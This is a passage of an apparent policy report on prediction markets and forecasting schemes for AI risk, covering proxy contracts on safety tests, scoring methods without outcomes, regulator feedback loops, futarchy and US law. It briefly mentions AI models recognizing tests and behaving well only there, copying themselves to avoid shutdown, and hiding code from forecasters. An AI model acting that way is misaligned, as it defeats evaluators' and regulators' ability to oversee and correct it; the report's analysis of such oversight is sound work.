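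|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response fails, by 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics, by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible, by 2030 | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites | 0.28% |

The most informative questions are about events that are themselves disasters, but these are rare, so a market on them would also be hard to calibrate. Frequent, easily settled events tend to reveal less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction alongside four of the better indicators, but the extinction question stays open until 2100.

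The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI. By the end, the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. Tests of dangerous abilities were comparatively promising ways to narrow this gap, and both groups said they would learn something if testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the paper estimates that one of the best questions settling by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap, so even a perfect forecast of the test result would leave most of the disagreement in place.

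To estimate the chance of disaster from a pass rate, an official needs to know how often models would pass in worlds headed for disaster and in other worlds. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5%, and models pass 40% of the time in worlds headed for disaster and 60% of the time in others. A pass then lowers the chance to 3.4%, and a failure raises it to 7.3%. If the market price of a pass rises from 62 to 90 cents, the chance of disaster falls only from 4.9% to 3.8%.

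A pass could even raise the estimated chance of disaster, from 5% to 7.3%, if the most dangerous models recognize tests, behave well in them and so pass 90% of the time. All these figures are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones until there have been several disasters.

Researchers can check whether test scores predict smaller harms, and so far the evidence that they do is weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that benchmark results don't reliably predict how models behave in use, and describes error-prone models that scored about as well as more reliable ones. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 benchmarks, warns that halving a model's toxicity score may not halve the harm it does.

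Safety tests also often give conflicting results. Wang, Han and Shang (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three tests for AI agents ranked the same 18 models differently. On one test, a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of 21 models. Averaging several tests doesn't solve the problem. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined a well-known safety score that averages five benchmarks and found that several separate traits predicted models' answers far better than a single trait did.

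Wang and colleagues found fairly close agreement between two tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.72. A pass rate on one set of attacks may therefore be a reasonable guide to results on another, which is useful to a company choosing a model, but it provides little evidence about catastrophe.

Scores on safety benchmarks could also rise while the danger grows. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Ren and others in which scores on many of these benchmarks rose with general ability. More able models might then pass more tests and also be able to do more damage. Even if traders forecast every score correctly, their prices could falsely reassure the public.

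The main danger of proxies is that news reports would probably treat the price of a contract on passing a test as if it measured the chance of catastrophe. That price would change daily and look precise, while the chance of catastrophe would have no price. The operator could reduce the confusion by naming each contract after its test, never calling a group of prices a safety index, and printing experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe beside the prices.

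### Rewards without an outcome

Experts have little reason to work hard on estimates that nobody will ever score. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that rewards due after a global catastrophe don't motivate anyone. An expert who will be paid only if the world survives earns the most by saying that the risk is zero. Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods that reward forecasts by comparing them with other people's forecasts, so the sponsor can pay immediately.

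In reciprocal scoring, one of the simplest methods, the sponsor divides forecasters into two teams and rewards each person for coming close to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to search for the truth, the best strategy is to search for it too. But *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) shows that forecasters can also be rewarded for laziness. If three people win a prize for agreeing on how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, they can all say zero. The proposed defenses are to recruit people with good records, keep the teams from communicating, and have outside judges reward good explanations.

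Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions that settled within a month, on topics such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. The first competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, the second competed for prizes for accuracy, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. Their median scores were −0.52, −0.53 and −0.34, where lower is better. The first two groups were about equally accurate, although the second did slightly better on another measure.

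Lehmann points out that this was an easy version of the problem. Participants were predicting the answers of people known to forecast well who were competing on real outcomes, so guessing the panel's answer was almost the same task as guessing the truth. Nobody knows which panel is right about AI extinction. Rewarding people for matching the skeptics in the 2023 study would draw answers toward 0.12%, and rewarding them for matching the worried group would draw answers toward 20%, so the sponsor would largely determine the estimate by choosing the panel.

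Such methods also give a forecaster who alone knows of a dangerous result no reason to use it, because the other team's median won't reflect it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams rarely miss anything. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. That argument works for an obscure article, but not for a result that an AI company keeps secret.

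*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market based on this idea. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability, so a 5% probability gives an average of 20 forecasts. Nearly everyone's payment depends on how close they came to the last forecast, which stands in for the truth because the last forecaster has seen the most information. But if all the traders share a mistake, they will be paid as if they were right.

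AI forecasters could share mistakes even more easily, since they learn from similar data. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* grades each AI model against a combination of other models' forecasts, and reports that these grades closely track later grades based on real outcomes. That supports using the method on ordinary questions, but nobody can check extinction forecasts the same way.

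### Trout's plan for AI insurance

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a related method for setting government fees. Developers above a certain level of computing power would have to buy government insurance against AI disasters and pay a fee for each training run. Every year or so, the government would ask independent experts and the developers how likely various disasters were, and base the fees on their answers. Trout suggests spending the revenue on safety research.

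The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, invented by the psychologist Drazen Prelec. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The scoring rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose people typically predict that 20% of the group will put the risk above 1%, but 30% do. Each person in that 30% earns ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20), or about 0.41 points, for their answer, while everyone else loses about 0.13. In theory, people who believe that others are answering honestly can expect to score highest by answering honestly themselves.

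Developers would have a strong reason to lie. If a disaster would cost $500 billion and the survey's estimate of its probability is 0.1%, the fee might be $500 million. A developer whose answer could lower the estimate from 0.1% to 0.099% would save $5 million. Trout proposes either much larger rewards for honest answers or ignoring a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. The second remedy gives each developer a reason to exaggerate the risk so that its competitors pay more. Trout also wants heavy fines for collusion and rewards for people who report it.

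The plan avoids the payout problem because it collects fees and rewards experts before any disaster. Trout concedes in a footnote that a government could not compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, so for that risk the fee would work as a tax rather than insurance. A tax can still make developers more careful if the estimate it is based on is roughly right.

There is little evidence for the Truth Serum itself. Lehmann found that most experiments told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the scoring. That message often works, but experts on AI would probably study the scoring rules before answering. In one study, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings, but gave 44% when the donation was real. People who had received the message said they would give 47%. The method also assumes that people start from similar beliefs, which is plainly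 false of AI risk. In experiments with a related method, participants soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, and people paid a flat fee were more honest.

Lehmann concludes that governments shouldn't rely on any of these methods yet. A cautious government could still try reciprocal scoring with two panels, one of people skeptical of AI risk and one of people worried about it, and have separate groups of forecasters predict each panel's median. It should publish both estimates and the reasons for them, because averaging 0.12% and 20% would give a figure almost nobody on either panel believed.

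## What happens when officials and the public act on the price

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of an AI incident can affect whether the incident happens. If the estimated risk is high, the government may stop the model, the developer may fix it or customers may drop it, and the estimate then turns out to be too high. Traders will expect these reactions and allow for them when they bet.

### A price that cannot settle

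Suppose a contract pays $1 if Model M causes a serious incident within a year, and a regulator has promised to pause the model whenever the price is above 20 cents. Every trader knows that the risk is 30% without a pause and 5% with one. If the price is 30 cents, the regulator will pause the model, so the contract will be worth 5 cents and traders will sell. If the price is 5 cents, the regulator will not pause the model, so the contract will be worth 30 cents and traders will buy. No price can be accurate, because the contract is worth 5 cents at any price above 20 cents and 30 cents at any other price.

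The price would probably swing back and forth around 20 cents, and whether Model M was paused would depend on who traded last before the regulator checked it. The price could stay at 20 cents only if traders thought a pause was 40% likely at that price, since 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 30 = 20, but a firm promise rules out that uncertainty.

Other reactions can produce two stable prices instead of none. Suppose a pause takes effect a month after the regulator announces it, and the developer would use that month to rush out a barely tested version, raising the risk from 10% to 30%. At 10 cents, nobody expects a pause, so the developer doesn't rush and the risk stays at 10%. At 30 cents, the developer expects a pause and rushes, so the risk rises to 30%. Either price becomes correct if traders expect it, so a price of 30 cents would not show that the model was dangerous to begin with.

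### Officials who follow prices

Economists found the same problem in monetary policy. A central bank that wants 2% inflation might raise interest rates whenever private forecasts go above 2%. If this worked perfectly, the forecasts would always be 2%, and the bank could no longer use them to decide when to act. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that strictly targeting forecasts is usually inconsistent with any stable set of expectations, and that looser rules based on forecasts often allow more than one such set. They conclude that a central bank can learn from private forecasts but still needs its own model of the economy.

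Bank regulators who watch share prices face a similar difficulty. As Knowledge at Wharton explains, investors who expect the government to rescue a bank may bid up its shares, which hides the weakness that would justify a rescue. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) works out when an official can still learn from such a price. The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a pause cuts a model's risk by 20 percentage points, and the regulator wants to pause any model whose risk would otherwise be above 20%. If one model's risk is 30% without a pause and another's is 10%, contracts on both will trade at 10 cents, because traders expect the regulator to pause only the first. The regulator then can't tell from the price which model to pause.

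The government can tell the models apart if its own estimate of each model's risk is always off by less than 10 points. In Bond and colleagues' theory, the official's error must be less than half the effect of intervening. When the error is close to that limit, the market can also settle on prices that lead to too many or too few interventions. If the official's information is much worse, no stable price exists, so the official can't use the market and dealers would probably stop trading. These results hold even though the theory assumes that traders know everything about the underlying danger. A government therefore couldn't close its testing body and rely on the market instead.

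The best remedy Bond and colleagues find is a second market on whether the official will act. In the example, a contract on a pause would trade near $1 for the dangerous model and near zero for the other. The regulator could then add back the 20 points that traders expect a pause to remove, and see that the dangerous model's underlying risk is 30%. But the regulator would have to know how much a pause reduces the risk, which nobody has measured for AI.

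Committing to a gentler rule helps less. Suppose the regulator of the original Model M replaced its threshold with a lottery, in which the chance of a pause rose steadily from zero at 10 cents to 100% at 30 cents. The price would settle at about 19 cents, where the chance of a pause is 44%. The market would be stable, but a model with a 30% risk would go unpaused more than half the time.

Acting on prices can also discourage informed traders from revealing what they know. Suppose Model M's contract trades at 10 cents, and a researcher finds a flaw that raises the risk to 30%. If the researcher buys until the price passes 20 cents, the regulator will pause the model and the contracts will be worth 5 cents each. The researcher makes more money by stopping at 19 cents and telling nobody. Every other informed trader would have the same reason to stop there, so the price could stay just under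 the threshold however dangerous the model was. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) likewise finds that speculators may trade less on what they know when a government learns from the price.

### Abaluck's tripwire

Abaluck's plan also ties a pause to a forecast. AI forecasters with access to company secrets would estimate the chance of disaster, and a high estimate would stop work on the most advanced models, which people would then audit. Companies could resume once the forecast had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Many existing proposals require safeguards once a model has shown a dangerous ability, but Abaluck objects that this may be too late, because the model may already have become dangerous in ways that nobody measured.

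Abaluck doesn't discuss the feedback loop, but the wording of the forecasts mostly avoids it. The forecasters estimate the chance of disaster if a company's current or planned work continues. For Model M they would answer 30% even if they were sure that a pause was coming. During the pause they would estimate the risk if work resumed, which would stay at 30% until the developer fixed something. If the regulator used an ordinary forecast instead, it would see the risk fall to 5% on the day the pause began, lift the pause, and soon have to impose it again.

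The loop can return in longer forecasts. A 12-month forecast that assumes a model's release doesn't rule out a pause in the third month. Suppose the risk is 30% if Model M stays in use all year and 8% if the regulator withdraws it at the first sign of trouble, and the forecasters think there is an 80% chance that the regulator would do so. Their forecast would then be 12.4%, below the 20% that would trigger a pause. That is reasonable if the regulator can spot trouble on its own, but not if it is relying on the forecasters to warn it. The question should ask for the risk if there is no pause at any time during the 12 months. Any market prices that the forecasters use would need the same condition.

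A forecast that triggers a pause is also hard to check. If the forecasters wrongly gave ten safe models a 30% risk, the regulator would pause all ten, and nobody would learn that the forecasts were wrong. Abaluck proposes testing the forecasters on more frequent events, such as security incidents short of disaster, but accurate forecasts of those events wouldn't show whether the alarms about disasters were justified.

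The plan also gives companies a strong reason to hide evidence. Abaluck would punish serious concealment with fines, the loss of permission to train or release models, and criminal charges, and would keep companies from knowing which forecasters were assessing them. AI models might also hide code from the forecasters, and Abaluck thinks nobody can entirely prevent this. The plan doesn't specify what level of risk should trigger action, except that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action.

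### Betting on a year without a pause

A market can apply Abaluck's solution with conditional contracts, which count only if a stated condition is met. For example, a contract could pay $1 if Model M causes a serious incident within a year, but return all money if the regulator orders a pause. If everyone knows that the risk without a pause is 30%, traders will pay 30 cents whether or not they expect a pause. The price can then settle, and the regulator can safely act on it.

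In practice, though, the regulator often knows things that traders don't, and this distorts the price. Suppose 100 models look the same to traders, but 50 have a hidden flaw. Without a pause, a flawed model has a 50% chance of causing an incident and a sound one has a 10% chance, so the average risk is 30%. The regulator sees confidential test results and pauses 45 of the flawed models. The 55 models still in use include only 5 flawed ones, and on average they will cause 7.5 incidents, a rate of about 14%. Traders who understand this will pay about 14 cents, even though the average risk without any pauses is 30%.

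Comparing that price with the price of a contract that counts only if the regulator orders a pause would be even more misleading. If a pause cuts a flawed model's risk from 50% to 15%, the second contract will trade at 15 cents, because all the paused models are flawed. An official who compared 15 cents with 14 might conclude that pauses make incidents slightly more likely.

### The argument over futarchy

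Futarchy, Hanson's scheme for choosing policies by betting on their results, relies on this kind of comparison. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that it therefore can't work as advertised. Suppose people bet on the chance of nuclear war if President Trump orders a no-fly zone over Ukraine. They would consider the danger of American and Russian forces shooting at each other, but also the chance that a president who gave such an order might be about to take other risks. The price would include both.

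Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, using an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. People bet on heads for both coins, but only the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other gets their money back. Although coin A is more likely to land heads, coin B is the better bet, because its buyers will win if other traders discover that it always lands heads, and will get a refund if traders discover that it always lands tails and its price falls.

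Bolton Bailey tried this in a real market. People bid far more for coin B than for coin A until a day before trading closed, when Bailey announced the truth about coin B and the prices became right.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are badly biased, but says the bias arises when new information comes out after traders set a price and before someone makes the decision. He has discussed this since 1999, and suggests letting people with the decision-maker's information trade, announcing the time of a decision shortly beforehand, or making some decisions at random. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the operator can open a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson acknowledges that decision markets estimate what will happen if someone makes a decision, which can differ from what the decision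 will cause.

One of Dynomight's readers offered a partial defense. If a trader's bid is about to cause a coin to be flipped, the trader can't count on a refund, so the prices of likely choices should be less distorted than those of unlikely ones. The market might still rank the best option first. But a pause is expensive, so a regulator needs to know how much risk it would remove, not just that it would remove some.

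Hanson's remedies are harder to apply to AI than to company decisions. The people who know what the regulator knows include the testing body's staff, who shouldn't be trading at all. Announcing the time of the decision would help if the regulator relied only on published evidence, but confidential test results would still bias the price. Random decisions would give the right price, but the regulator would sometimes have to leave running a model it believed was dangerous.

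The regulator could make such cases rare, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that the sponsor risks very large losses when the chance of choosing the worse option is very small. For example, if contracts counted only in the one case in 100 that a lottery decided, they would have to pay 100 times as much to give traders the same reason to do research. With b at $10,000, a market maker's maximum loss on a question would rise from $6,930 to $693,000. A lottery makes more sense for a minor decision, such as which borderline models get an extra round of tests.

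Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat the prices like other correlations. That seems right, although demand may be low. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has asked conditional questions about policies, but that the people who might have used the answers mostly haven't.

### How people read a published probability

Most of the public would see the price in a news story, and research on elections suggests that many would misunderstand it. Before the 2016 presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) found in experiments that such forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Probabilistic Forecasting Can Mislead Voters About Certainty of Election Outcomes*,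 people thought the race was much less close than it was. Some of the evidence on voting comes from an economic game in which people voted less when the odds were very high or very low, according to the Pew Research Center, and the effect on real elections is less certain.

Election forecasts probably confuse some readers because they can give either a candidate's chance of winning or the expected share of the vote, and both are percentages. Messing discusses this problem on Good Authority. If a candidate is expected to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, the chance of winning is about 84%. A reader who mistakes the 84% for the vote share will expect a landslide.

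Readers can make the same mistake with contracts on AI tests. Under the draft contract, a model that resists 94% of attacks has less than a 10% chance of passing, and a newspaper reader could easily think that it resists less than 10% of attacks. The operator should therefore publish the expected score beside the chance of passing. Vincent, in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes*, asks whether the odds that journalists quote are really probabilities. When hardly anyone has traded a contract, its odds often are not probabilities.

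Reassuring odds could also make people careless. A hospital might stop checking an AI model's advice because the market puts the chance of an incident at 2%, and the chance would then be higher than 2%. This is only an analogy to experiments on voting, which looked at whether people stay home when a candidate seems certain to win.

### Familiarity and trust

Americans don't know much about prediction markets. In an early 2026 Ipsos poll, described in FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets*, 42% had never heard of them and only 21% were familiar with them. Navigator Research's *Americans Oppose Unfair Prediction Markets Usage, Even if Few Are Following It* reports that 71% had recently heard little or nothing about them.

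The investment firm Paradigm's *February 2026 Poll on Prediction Markets* (2026) found much more interest, with a quarter of likely voters looking at the odds for information and 17% betting. But in the Ipsos poll, only 3% had used Kalshi in the past six months and 1% had used Polymarket, so Paradigm's figures are probably too high.

Polls on trust give conflicting results. Scripps News' *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading* reports that about three-quarters of both Republicans and Democrats don't trust the exchanges to stop bad actors, and that 65% of respondents agreed that the markets are "no different from gambling operations". Yet Axios' *Americans pledge trust in prediction markets and sportsbooks* (2026) reports that Polymarket ranked 45th in a survey of company reputations, above Ford, Disney and Bank of America. Neither poll measured whether people believe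 the odds. Someone who thinks insiders are cheating could still trust the price, perhaps even more because insiders trade on what they know.

### Informing the public or pricing the facts

The public has sometimes learned things from market odds that experts missed. In June 2025, many Middle East specialists dismissed the idea that the United States would attack Iran's nuclear program. Markets put the chance of strikes that week at 58%, and bombers were already on their way. Asterisk adds that people can benefit without visiting an exchange, because news organizations quote the prices. Official prices on AI tests could similarly show the public that traders doubt a developer's claims.

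That benefit seems to depend on the event already having wide public attention. No hospital system or disease agency adopted Kalshi's COVID-19 prices, and Asterisk says that Metaculus has had little effect on institutions despite ten years of well-calibrated forecasts. An attack test would rarely get as much attention as a war.

Goodell Ugalde argues that prediction markets do harm by turning disputed facts into something people can trade. Traders then profit from how others describe an event, and may try to change the description. More than $23 million in Polymarket bets came to depend on a report by the Israeli journalist Emanuel Fabian that a missile had struck near Jerusalem. Some bettors pressed Fabian to write that only missile fragments had landed, and threatened him when he refused.

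Goodell Ugalde also cites a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 presidential election. The same contract often had different prices on different exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the gaps increased as election day approached. Clinton and Huang warn that such markets may end up "constructing rather than reflecting political realities" if journalists and politicians treat the prices as objective.

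Intimidation is a real danger for contracts on AI incidents, because an official who had to rule on whether something was a serious incident would be in Fabian's position. The danger is smaller for contracts on a pass rate that comes from fixed rules and many separate verdicts, especially if the graders are anonymous. Goodell Ugalde wants regulators to treat threats against journalists and researchers as market abuse, and a government operator should treat threats against its own graders the same way.

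### Publish, review or trigger

The government disturbs the forecast least if it publishes the price without acting on it. Developers and customers will still react, but gradually, and the main reason to manipulate the price will be publicity. Yet no government could credibly promise to ignore a 60% chance of a serious incident. Traders would expect it to intervene, so the price would understate the chance of an incident if the government did nothing.

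An automatic trigger is fast, and ministers can't delay it for political reasons. But it makes the feedback loop as strong as it can be and manipulation much more valuable. With b at $10,000, a rival could get Model M paused by spending about $730 to push the price of an incident from 15 to 21 cents. The false alarm wouldn't last, because traders who knew that the risk was 15% would sell at 21 cents, and the regulator could guard against it by using the average price over two weeks. When the price is too low, traders have less reason to correct it, because pushing it past the threshold gets the model paused and wipes out their profit. An automatic trigger is therefore more likely to miss a real danger than to keep raising false alarms.

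Conditional contracts don't remove the temptation to stay quiet. A trader who knows that Model M is dangerous earns nothing if the regulator orders a pause and the operator returns the money. The trader does better to wait until the regulator has decided against a pause, and then buy. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that, in some markets used to decide policy, a fully informed trader can profit by bringing about a worse decision. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a forum post on cryptocurrency projects that use futarchy, describes ways to make a worthless proposal look good to the market. It concludes that such projects still need human reviewers.

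Using a high price to prompt a review is the best of the three. Suppose officials investigate Model M whenever its price is above 20 cents, and one investigation in five leads to a pause. If the contract is worth 5 cents after a pause and 30 cents otherwise, it is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 30, or 25 cents, and the price can settle there. If more than 40% of investigations led to a pause, the contract's value would fall below 20 cents and the loop would return, so officials should base reviews on the price of a conditional contract. A rival who pushed up the price would get Model M investigated instead of paused, and the officials' own tests would probably expose the false alarm. Those tests would also give the regulator the independent evidence it needs to interpret the price. Developers would still want to hold the price down if a low price meant less testing, so a high price should add a review,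 but a low price should never cancel a scheduled test.

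## The law and politics of a state operator

A government that wanted to use prices this way would first have to keep its market open. In July 2003 the US Defense Department canceled a public prediction market on the Middle East one day after two senators denounced it, and before the public had traded on it. One of its designers still says the senators misdescribed it.

### The Policy Analysis Market

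The market was a project of DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. Hanson, who worked on it, describes the design in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Every quarter, traders would have forecast the military activity, political instability and economic growth of eight countries, along with American military and financial involvement in each. Other contracts would have covered world trade, American military casualties and Western casualties from terrorism. There would have been about a hundred basic markets, but the designers cared most about combinations of them, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and the price of oil.

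Combinations are hard to trade, because few people want the same one at the same time. In an early trial, a dozen students trading real money over several days made only about a dozen trades. The team then switched to an automated market maker. In laboratory tests, six traders used it to set 255 prices in five minutes, more accurately than with the two other methods the team tried. The budget for subsidizing traders was $50,000, so the designers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

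At a press conference on July 28, 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan called the Pentagon project a "federal betting parlor on atrocities and terrorism" (Brooks and Rosenzweig). By the next morning, John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had announced that the Pentagon had agreed to stop it (Mark, 2003, *Pentagon Folds Hand in Online Terrorism Futures Scheme*). Meirowitz and Tucker (2004), in *Learning from Terrorism Markets*, quote newspapers that called the market "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". Senator Barbara Boxer told the deputy defense secretary that whoever thought of it should lose their career, RCR Wireless reported. A commercial betting site soon offered odds on whether John Poindexter, the head of the DARPA office responsible, would keep his job until the end of August (Nextgov, 2003, *DOD's misguided bet on the future*).

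Hanson says the central charge, that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks, was false. The charge came from the project's website, where the president of the company building the market had put two examples, the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack, in the faint background of a sample screen. Nobody in Congress asked whether the charge was true or whether DARPA could drop the offensive parts, and DARPA did not defend itself.

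Hanson is convincing about the size of the bets, since nobody could finance an attack with a few tens of dollars. But the senators had some basis for their complaint. The plan included a contract on casualties from terrorism, and two months earlier DARPA's own report to Congress had described the wider program in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel.

The project was also politically weak before the press conference. The Senate had already voted to cut off money for Poindexter's whole office because of another program, which would have searched personal records for signs of terrorism. In response to that program, Congress had required DARPA to get its approval before deploying new technology. Roll Call's *One Defense Program Down, One to Go for Dorgan and Wyden* (2003) reports that Wyden asked whether the market broke that law. Roll Call also reported that 1,000 people were due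 to sign up that Friday and start trading on October 1. Hanson remembers a slower plan, in which 100 testers would each receive $100 and public trading would not start until January 2004. On either account, registration was days away when most of Congress first heard of the market.

### Quieter closures

After 2003 the American intelligence agencies kept experimenting with prediction markets but, as Brooks and Rosenzweig put it, became more cautious with their rhetoric. Their internal market drew more than 4,000 users and 190,000 trades in the 2010s, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rise of Geopolitical Prediction Markets*. It later closed, and the agencies don't seem to have published a detailed explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' memo attributes the failure of such efforts in general to internal politics. Brooks and Rosenzweig suspect that senior officials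 won't accept that a crowd might judge better than they do.

The internal market used points and outsiders couldn't see it, and nobody accused its operators of taking bets on atrocities. It still closed, which suggests that a government market needs an official who uses the prices and will fight for the budget. A public market on AI risk would need such an official as much as it would need protection from senators.

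### Which objections apply to AI

The complaint about profiting from death would apply fully to contracts on AI disasters and partly to contracts on serious incidents. Brooks and Rosenzweig give the example of an assassin who bets on a politician's death and then commits the murder. A contract on a pass rate doesn't pay anyone for hurting people, because a failed test harms nobody. But a hostile politician could easily describe a contract on whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons as a government bet on biological weapons.

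Small stakes would not be much of a defense, since hardly anyone noticed that the stakes in the Policy Analysis Market were tiny in 2003. A government would do better to publish the full list of contracts months ahead, brief the legislature, and keep disasters out of both the contracts and any illustrations. It should also choose the host agency carefully, because the Policy Analysis Market suffered from its association with a surveillance program. A market on AI risk could suffer similarly if its host agency were fighting with Congress over something else.

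### What American law allows

Any exchange that offers event contracts to the American public must register with the CFTC. A registered exchange can certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it the next business day, according to *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the CFTC's June proposal for new rules. Exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and must watch for abuses.

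Congress also let the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity illegal under federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency has used that power only twice, in 2012 and 2023, both times against contracts on elections. The law firm Cahill (2026) describes the agency's 2011 rule as a flat ban on all five kinds of contract, although the CFTC says it has always judged them case by case.

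Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reports that the CFTC approved a replacement rule on December 4. According to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026), a contract involves one of the five activities under the new rule only if its settlement depends on something happening in that activity. Even then, the CFTC must weigh the public interest before it blocks the contract. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication.

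Contracts on pass rates and detection rates should be allowed under this rule, because a testing body that attacks a model with the developer's permission commits no crime. A contract on an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen would fall under terrorism, and one on AI-assisted hacking under illegal activity. A contract on an AI agent breaking into a company's computers without being told to would be harder to classify. Hacking is a crime, but criminal law generally requires a guilty state of mind, and it is unclear whether anyone would have had one.

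Another problem is that contracts naming a single developer may fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rather than the CFTC. Katten notes that the SEC regulates swaps that refer to a single security or issuer. If failing a test would badly damage the finances of a publicly traded company, lawyers could argue that the SEC has jurisdiction over a contract on that test.

The best precedent for contracts on a developer's model is the CFTC's approval, in June 2010, of contracts on films' opening-weekend ticket sales. An independent company would collect the figures, and the employees who compiled them could not trade. Studios that traded on their own films had to set up internal barriers, and anyone with a large position who also controlled a film's marketing budget or release date had to tell the exchange about those decisions. Similar conditions would suit AI developers. But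 studios had raised concerns about the contracts, and a month later Congress outlawed them before anyone had traded one. AI companies could lobby for a similar ban.

### Officials, states and universities

The CFTC stepped up its work on insider trading in 2026. Katten reports that the agency issued an advisory in February and brought its first insider trading case involving event contracts in April. Exchanges must collect data on traders' identities from January 29, 2027, according to *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026). In 2010 Congress banned federal employees from using secrets from their jobs to trade futures or swaps for personal gain, and in 2012 it extended the ban to its own members and staff. In January 2026 Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill aimed specifically at officials who trade on prediction markets.

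State gambling regulators dispute the CFTC's claim to "exclusive jurisdiction" because they see a contract on a football game as a bet that needs a state license. The CFTC's proposal cites a 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. In February the agency made the same jurisdiction argument to another appeals court, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in October the agency exempted licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it. That would make it easier to argue that sportsbook bets and event contracts are different products. Gayed mentions state lawsuits still under way in December, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that Native American tribes' authority over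 gambling is also at stake.

None of this litigation is about AI, but it could decide whether a private exchange can host contracts on AI tests. If the states won, an exchange that earns most of its money from sport might have to shrink or close.

Small research markets have avoided registration through no-action letters, in which CFTC staff state that they will not recommend enforcement as long as the operator keeps to certain conditions. The University of Iowa received its first letter in 1992, and the university's current terms limit how many people can use the market at once and how much each can risk. PredictIt, a nonprofit market that began under a New Zealand university, received its letter in 2014. That letter limits each trader's risk and restricts the site to politics and economic indicators. This excludes attack tests, so a university that wanted to run a market on AI risk would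 need a new letter. Staff can also try to withdraw a letter, as they did with PredictIt's in 2022.

### Whether an agency could start tomorrow

A federal agency could probably run a small real-money experiment under existing law, but not a permanent market. The CFTC might not be the main obstacle, because the Commodity Exchange Act's definition of a swap excludes any contract with the federal government as a counterparty. An agency that sold contracts through its own market maker would be the counterparty to every trade, so it could argue that it needs no registration. It could not make that argument if it only matched traders with each other.

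That argument would also have drawbacks. The ban on federal employees trading on secrets covers futures and swaps, so it might not cover contracts that are neither. The agency would lose the CFTC's protection against state gambling laws. States normally can't regulate a federal agency, but they could still pursue a contractor that ran the site or handled the money.

The larger obstacle is that agencies may spend money only on purposes that Congress has approved, and generally have to hand money they receive to the Treasury. An agency that collected $91,600 from a trader in June could not simply pay it out to other traders in August. A research agency might get around this by paying a contractor to run a tiny market, as DARPA planned to do. Hanson adds that the designers considered markets inside government but rejected them, partly because of legal problems with making transfers between agencies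 conditional on an outcome. A permanent market would need a law that lets one body hold deposits, pay winners and cover a fixed loss, and that bans insiders from trading.

Federal agencies don't need a new law to run forecasting contests. They have had a general power to offer prizes since 2010, and if entry is free, nobody stakes any money.

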